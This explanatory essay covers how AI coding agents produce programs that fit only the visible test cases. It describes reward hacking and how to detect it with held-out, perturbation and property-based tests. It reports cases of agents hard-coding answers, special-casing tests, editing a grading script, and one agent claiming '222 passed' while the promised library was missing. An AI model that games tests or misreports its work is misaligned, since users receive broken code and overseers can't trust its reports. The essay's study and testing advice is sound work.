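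This usage is useful because anyone can calculate the gap for any model without deciding what the model knew. It also treats shortcuts and mistakes alike, since either one leaves the user with the same broken program.

The drawback is that honest mistakes, such as forgetting about days in `search`, count as misconduct. A weaker model that tries to write the whole program and fails on the hard parts will look more dishonest than a stronger one. The gap also misses some exploits, including the special case for 7 and Gemini's edited script.

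*ImpossibleBench* uses a narrower idea of exploiting a grader. A model can pass its tasks only by violating explicit instructions, so there is at least some reason to think that a model that passes knew it was breaking them. This usage covers the cases that matter most for trust. An agent that knowingly passes off a lookup table as a compiler might also misreport other work, whereas an agent that forgot to handle days probably needs better tests.

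But it is hard to establish what a model knows, so a strict definition that requires knowledge will leave out many real exploits, and it can also leave out habits that training has rewarded. If a model lists the eastbound trains because training rewarded lists thousands of times, it may not reason about the checker at all. Calling that an innocent mistake would hide the fact that training caused it.

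Anthropic's usage falls between these. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted by Taucher (2025) on a forum for users of the Lean proof assistant, defines reward hacking as maximising rewards in a way that technically satisfies the rules of a task but violates its purpose. Its examples are hard-coding (directly outputting expected values) and special-casing ("writing insufficiently general solutions" to pass tests). Special-casing could include `search` if the model left out days because no test needed them, but the definition doesn't settle whether that was the reason.

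What counts as a violation also depends on how well the rules are written. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi discusses a customer-service test in which the model found an indirect way to make a change that the policy seemed to prohibit. The benchmark marked this as a failure. Anthropic presented it as creative problem solving but acknowledged that such a workaround could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model stopped using the workaround when the policy stated that the aim was to prevent the change by any route.

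For code, it seems clearer to call the gap a generalisation gap and to use words like "exploitation" only when there is evidence about what the model knew. The measurement is just as useful, and readers don't have to guess whether a number reflects bugs or cheating.

### Why new inputs can't establish intent

Running code on new inputs is a good way to find a lookup table. `lookup`, for instance, returned 0 for every held-out duration. But the two agents at the start of this section delivered identical copies of `search`, so no test of the code can show which agent overlooked days and which gave up on them.

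In EvilGenie, 14 submissions across the three agents passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Gabor and colleagues reviewed them and classed seven as reward hacking, three as heuristics, and four as legitimate attempts. Of those four, three were too slow for a large input and one missed an edge case, so failing a held-out test was not enough to show that a submission had cheated.

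Held-out tests can also miss solutions that don't solve the general problem. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed all the visible and held-out tests because the tests covered the problem poorly. In other runs, Claude Code hard-coded a few answers and still failed some of the visible tests, so checking only the programs that passed would have missed these attempts.

The record of how the agent worked gives better evidence about its intent. It can show whether a general attempt failed just before the special case appeared, and whether the agent abandoned a better program for one that scored higher. Comments can also reveal intent, as with the guess about large inputs, and so can the final message. If an agent saw a test with days fail, removed the test and then reported full support for durations, its report contradicts the record.

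A reasoning model's written reasoning may also contain an explicit plan to satisfy the tests without solving the problem, which is strong evidence that it was exploiting the grader. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with two sets of multiple-choice questions, asking each question with and without a piece of grader code that revealed an answer. When the model switched to the revealed answer, Anthropic checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the code. The score for acknowledging it was 0.00 on both sets. Anthropic adds that leaving out an influence doesn't make a model deceptive. Newer models may acknowledge more, but the 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 still reports internal signs that the model was aware of being tested when its text didn't mention it.

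Experiments can show what a behaviour depends on. If a model stops writing special cases when the tests are hidden, it was writing them because it could see the tests. If a clearer instruction stops them, as it mostly did for GPT-5 on the contest problems, the model was able to do otherwise. These results describe a model's tendencies over many runs, though, and a particular program might still be the result of a mistake.

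Whoever judges the code also needs to see what the agent saw. Gabor and colleagues gave language models the problem and the finished program and asked them to identify reward hacking. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers know, missed no reward hacking. On two ambiguous problems where a test was wrong, GPT-5 missed code an agent had written to match the test. Gabor and colleagues think this code may have looked like an ordinary mistake because GPT-5 hadn't seen the tests.

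## How can a user expose or prevent a solution that fits only the examples?

To get a working duration function, a user needs an input on which the code fails or, better still, a request that leads the model to handle that input from the start. They don't have to find out why the code fits only the examples.

### Four tests for the duration function

The table shows four ways to look for such an input and what each program does with it. The visible cases are still "1h30m" and "2h15m".

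| Test | Input | Right answer | lookup | positions | search | parse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out case | 4d5h10m | 6070 | 0 | error | 310 | 6070 |
| Perturbation of "2h15m" | 2h16m | 136 | 0 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| Property test, one generated input | 1d0h0m | 1440 | 0 | error | 0 | 1440 |
| Boundary, two-digit hours | 10h00m | 600 | 0 | error | 600 | 600 |
| Boundary, final letter missing | 1h30 | 90 or refusal | 0 | 90 | 60 | error |

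A held-out case can catch any form of narrowing if it contains the feature the code neglects. "4d5h10m" contains days and exposes all three faulty programs, but "3h20m" would expose only the lookup table. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* chooses the cases by showing the main one for each decision the program has to make and hiding the variants. A user could show "1d2h30m" and hide "2d" and "1d45m".

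A *perturbation test* changes a detail of a visible case in a way that has a known effect on the answer, so the user doesn't have to work out a new answer by hand. For example, changing "1d2h30m" to "1d2h31m" exposed a special case. The same kind of change exposes `lookup` but misses `positions` and `search`, because they calculate their answers.

If the input contains names, a user can change them and check that the solution still works. The check for untrusted variables should give the same result after someone renames `user_comment` to `reply_text`, just as a rule about trains should still hold when the trains are renamed. Ana's sales program should still work after she renames the file and moves it to another folder.

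A property-based test checks a rule over many generated inputs. As Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, explain, it needs a property, a generator of valid inputs and an oracle, which is a way to tell whether the output is right. With Hypothesis, a Python tool for such tests, one for durations could look like this:

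```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(0, 30), st.integers(0, 23), st.integers(0, 59))
def test_duration(d, h, m):
    assert duration(f"{d}d{h}h{m}m") == d * 1440 + h * 60 + m
```

When a test fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails. For `search`, it should end up at "1d0h0m", which points to the days as the cause.

This test catches lookup tables, special cases and both narrow rules, but its generator always writes all three parts. It never produces "2d" or "45m", so a program that wrongly requires hours would pass. Leaving parts out at random fixes that. The choice of property also matters. If the test checked only that adding a minute to the input adds one to the answer, `search` would pass every time, because both answers would omit the same day and still differ by one.

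Boundary tests check inputs at the limits of size and format, such as the first duration with two-digit hours. That test catches `positions` but not `search`. The request doesn't specify the result for "1h30", so the user has to choose between 90 and an error. `search` returns 60, which is wrong either way. Boundary tests find faults only at limits that somebody thought of, and would miss a special case for an ordinary duration between those limits.

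### Sixty random inputs

Suppose the function fails on a share p of the durations it will receive. A random duration passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a solution fails on 5 per cent of inputs, a user who tests it on 60 random inputs has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of exposing the fault. If a rarer fault affects a fraction p of inputs, the user needs about 3/p random inputs for the same chance, or about 3,000 for a fault that affects one input in a thousand.

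Random tests can easily miss rare formats. If one duration in a thousand contains a day, a random sample of 60 has only about a 6 per cent chance of exposing the problem with `search`. Durations that contain a day are also the longest, so errors on them would lose the consultancy the most money.

Like the bound on the number of examples, the formula assumes that the test inputs are independent and come from the same source as the inputs the function will face later. For rows from Leeds, p is zero, so no number of them will reveal the problem with Munich's semicolons. Sixty durations copied from one client's timesheet may all have the same format, in which case they're worth little more than a single test.

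A user who suspects a weakness can raise p by generating more of the inputs likely to trigger it. If a generator puts a day in half of its durations, p for `search` rises to 50 per cent, and five inputs then expose the fault 97 per cent of the time. The failure rate no longer estimates how often the code will fail in use.

Some faults need a much more specific generator. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that generic random inputs almost never trigger. Half of them appear only when an input meets several conditions at once. AI agents had to read the documentation, work out which properties should always hold and write generators to test them. When instructed to write property tests, the best model found 83.4 per cent of the bugs and the worst found 42.1 per cent. Because of how the bugs were chosen, these results don't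 show how common such bugs are, but they do show that code can pass tests on generic random inputs and still be wrong.

### How many wrong programs get through

Researchers can use programming contests to measure the value of stronger tests, because the contest sites can provide a separate verdict on each program. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to create HardTests, a collection of tests for 26,600 contest problems.

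Some test inputs imitate the samples in the problem statement. Others come from small programs that generate random valid inputs, sometimes separately for each kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no". For the last group, GPT-4o describes several flawed solutions, lists situations in which they would fail, and writes programs to generate inputs that create those situations.

He and colleagues then checked how many of the programs that passed were actually correct. Turned around, their figures give the percentage of accepted programs that were wrong, averaged over four levels of difficulty:

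| Programs written by | Inputs like the samples | With random inputs added | With flaw-seeking inputs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 57.6 | 35.3 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 46.9 | 26.8 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 19.1 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| People | 37.3 | 23.2 | 20.9 |

A user who tries a few more inputs that look like the examples may still accept many wrong programs. Going from the weakest tests to the strongest cut the share of wrong programs by nearly two thirds for the 7B model and GPT-4o. The stronger tests also rejected a few more correct programs, up to about two in a hundred.

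Each step added more tests as well as new kinds of tests, so part of the improvement may come from the larger number. HardTests had an average gain of about 11 percentage points over two earlier test collections on AI-written code. On programs written by people, one of those collections, TACO, did slightly better than HardTests. The three language models are also old, and current ones would submit fewer wrong programs.

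Random inputs aren't enough, partly because they can miss programs that are too slow. He and colleagues give the example of summing the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A simple program follows each path step by step. It finishes quickly on a random tree, where path length grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. If the tree is a single chain of 100,000 points, the average path has about 50,000 steps and the program needs about five billion. Of the three models' wrong programs, 30 per cent failed because they exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9 per cent of those written by people.

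*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares test inputs written by coding agents with the same number of random inputs. The agents received a problem statement and one correct solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs meant to break other people's solutions. On submissions that the contest site AtCoder had rejected, the agents' inputs came within 1.7 percentage points of the site's own hidden tests, while the random inputs fell 10.9 points short.

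The agents also found faults that the official tests had missed. Tests written by one agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, exposed 589 of 20,375 accepted submissions (2.9 per cent) as wrong. People wrote these programs, so the figure isn't an error rate for AI code, but it shows that even carefully prepared hidden tests can accept wrong programs.

Both studies got the expected answers by running several correct solutions and checking that their outputs agreed. Someone who asks for a new function usually has no correct version to compare it with, which is a good reason to check instead for properties that any correct output should have.

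### Property tests on software that agents built

In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried property-based testing on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. Claude Opus 5 wrote one set of tests from the code alone. For another set, it had to list properties from the requirements before it could open the code.

The tests exposed 169 distinct candidate bugs. Both methods found 70 of them, the method that started from the requirements found another 56, and the method that used only the code found another 43. The requirements-based method needed 566 tests, and the code-only method needed 1,384.

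One bug resembles `search` in that the code worked in the usual situations but failed in another that the requirements covered. In a photo-sharing application, following a public account was supposed to take effect immediately. The test tried this from six starting states between two accounts, such as after an unfollow or a block, and five worked. In the sixth, a follow request was still pending from when the account was private. Following the account after it became public left the request pending, and the account's posts never reached the follower.

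The properties shouldn't come only from the code. A model given only the code of `search` could reasonably infer that the function adds hours and minutes, and then write a test that `search` passes. A similar problem arose in a chat application where one piece of code let a member remove someone of equal rank and another didn't. Both methods detected the conflict. The requirements allowed removal, but the method without access to them proposed changing the piece that was correct.

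Reading the code still helps. In a shop application, it revealed that one route turned an empty quantity into 1 and added the item to the cart. Testers working from the requirements might not have checked for this silent failure.

These applications had no list of known bugs, so Shukla and colleagues had another Claude Opus 5 agent judge the failing tests. People checked 25 of the candidates and agreed with the agent on all 25. The study didn't compare property tests with ordinary examples, and many of the bugs, such as a change disappearing when two people save at the same moment, have nothing to do with narrowing.

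*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared property tests with example tests, both written by Claude Sonnet 4, on 16 faulty programs. Each kind caught 11 of them, and together they caught 13. The sample is small, and the programs were a benchmark's standard solutions rather than AI-written code, but the result is some reason to use both kinds of test.

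The method finds real bugs in established software. Naziri and colleagues ran AI-written property tests on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and reported 180 bugs. Other people had already reported 44 of these, and maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest.

### Describing the inputs in words

Testing finds a narrow program after the model has written it. A more careful request might prevent it:

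> Write a function that converts a duration to minutes. A duration has days, hours and minutes, in that order, as whole numbers followed by d, h and m. Any of the three can be missing, but not all of them. For example, "1h30m" gives 90 and "2d45m" gives 2925. The function must work for every duration in this format, not only these examples. Raise an error for any other text. Never return a default value.

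The best evidence is about describing the format. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* gave models requests with two reasonable readings, such as "Remove duplicates from a list", where the result could keep the original order or be sorted. In one condition, three examples showed which reading was right, and in another, a sentence stated it.

The study covered 20 pairs of rules. One rule in each pair was usually closer to what the models did anyway, so the other is the harder test. These are the percentages of programs that followed the less usual rule on every new input:

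| Model | Rule shown by three examples | Rule stated in words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.1 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.5 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.3 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 31.7 | 43.3 |

The two 27B models could write the right program every time, but when given three examples, they wrote it only about two thirds of the time. All five models are fairly small, and the researchers switched off the newer Qwen models' reasoning mode, so the difference may be smaller for a frontier model. The study also tested which of two rules a model picks, not whether its code covers a whole input domain. Even so, a user who cares about a rule should state it clearly instead of relying on examples to convey it.

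There is less evidence that general reminders help. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (Cheng and Mastropaolo, 2026) compared five system prompts for code-writing models. The longer ones added requirements to handle "potential invalid inputs" and "sufficient edge cases to pass all potential unit tests". Longer prompts didn't consistently make the code more correct. The effect depended on the model, the programming language and other settings, and correctness fell in some combinations. One possible reason is that a model can't learn from "sufficient edge cases" that a duration can contain days.

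It's less clear whether it helps to tell a model that the examples are illustrations, and no controlled test seems to have isolated the effect of that instruction. The closest is a small experiment at Microsoft by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*. They asked two agents to rebuild a web page component as a library, a set of parts that other programs can reuse. The 222 tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In some runs, the instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

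With that wording, Claude Opus 4.7 built a working library in all three runs. GPT-5.5 did so in only one run, without ever using the tests. In its other two runs, it wrote most of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page. Those runs passed 221 and 222 tests, although parts of the library did nothing. With looser instructions, Claude bypassed some of the library in two of three runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in all three.

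The wording may have helped Claude, but with three runs each this could be chance, and the looser instructions also differed in other ways. The failure was also of a different kind, since the page behaved correctly but the reusable library was missing. The result suggests that such a sentence is easy to include but unwise to rely on.

The case for requiring an error for invalid input rests on reasoning rather than measurement. The requirement is useful mainly because it can work even when the model's code doesn't account for days. If a function reads hours and minutes and rejects any text it can't fully account for, "1d2h30m" raises an error instead of becoming 150. The request should specify the error explicitly, because a model told only to "handle" invalid input could return 0 or add one item to the cart.

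### Which examples to show and which to keep

As with the expense claims, examples rule out more programs when they differ in the features that matter, so "1h30m" and "2d45m" are a better pair than "1h30m" and "2h15m". This doesn't establish that a model will write better code when given the better pair.

*Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* made a similar comparison on 180 short problems. For each problem, the researchers chose one set of three examples that caught many faulty programs and another that caught few. On a separate collection of faulty programs, the strong sets caught 92.3 per cent and the weak sets 62.0 per cent. But models wrote correct code about as often with either set. The differences ranged from −0.6 to +1.1 percentage points, which chance could easily explain.

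The experiment can't rule out that varied examples help by a few points, and nearly all the faulty programs were correct programs that the researchers had altered slightly. Three examples, varied or not, seemed to be better than none by about 4 to 7 points. Giving varied examples is still reasonable advice, but the measured benefit comes from having examples at all.

If a demanding example improves the code little more than an ordinary one does, the user may lose little by showing the model the ordinary one and saving the demanding one for checking. The request still has to cover the saved case, and the user needs a new one after showing it to the model.

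### More examples, hidden tests and self-review

Adding visible examples doesn't reliably prevent a solution that fits only those examples. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, agents built from four visible cases did no better than those built from two, though there were too few builds to be sure. In the work by Zhao and colleagues, richer visible tests narrowed the gap for the SQL database but widened it for the C compiler.

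Hiding the text of the tests doesn't prevent the problem either. Ma and colleagues showed the agents only the names of the tests and whether each one passed, and GPT-5.5 still wrote code to fit them. Without any tests to work from, both agents built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the 222 tests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore tests it can see also changes little.

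An agent's opinion of its own work is weak evidence. One GPT-5.5 agent reported "222 passed" and said it had implemented the table with sorting, selection and resizing, but the code contained no library. In trials of self-review during kernel writing, results went up and down without a clear pattern.

Cole and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on failed attempts at the seven tasks where the visible score predicted the hidden one least well. In five of those tasks, the main failure was that the agent hadn't tested its work on cases like the hidden ones. On a database task, a Claude Opus model stress-tested its program only on patterns that its rules already handled, then stopped about an hour early after concluding that little improvement was left. An agent that overlooks days when it writes `search` will probably overlook them again when it writes the tests.

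Asking for new tests based on the request, and running them, seems more useful than asking whether the code is general. The exact instruction also matters. In Jing and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after exposing a single bug when the prompt asked for a failing test. When the prompt told it to use the Hypothesis testing library and test the whole documented specification, it found 81.2 per cent of the bugs.
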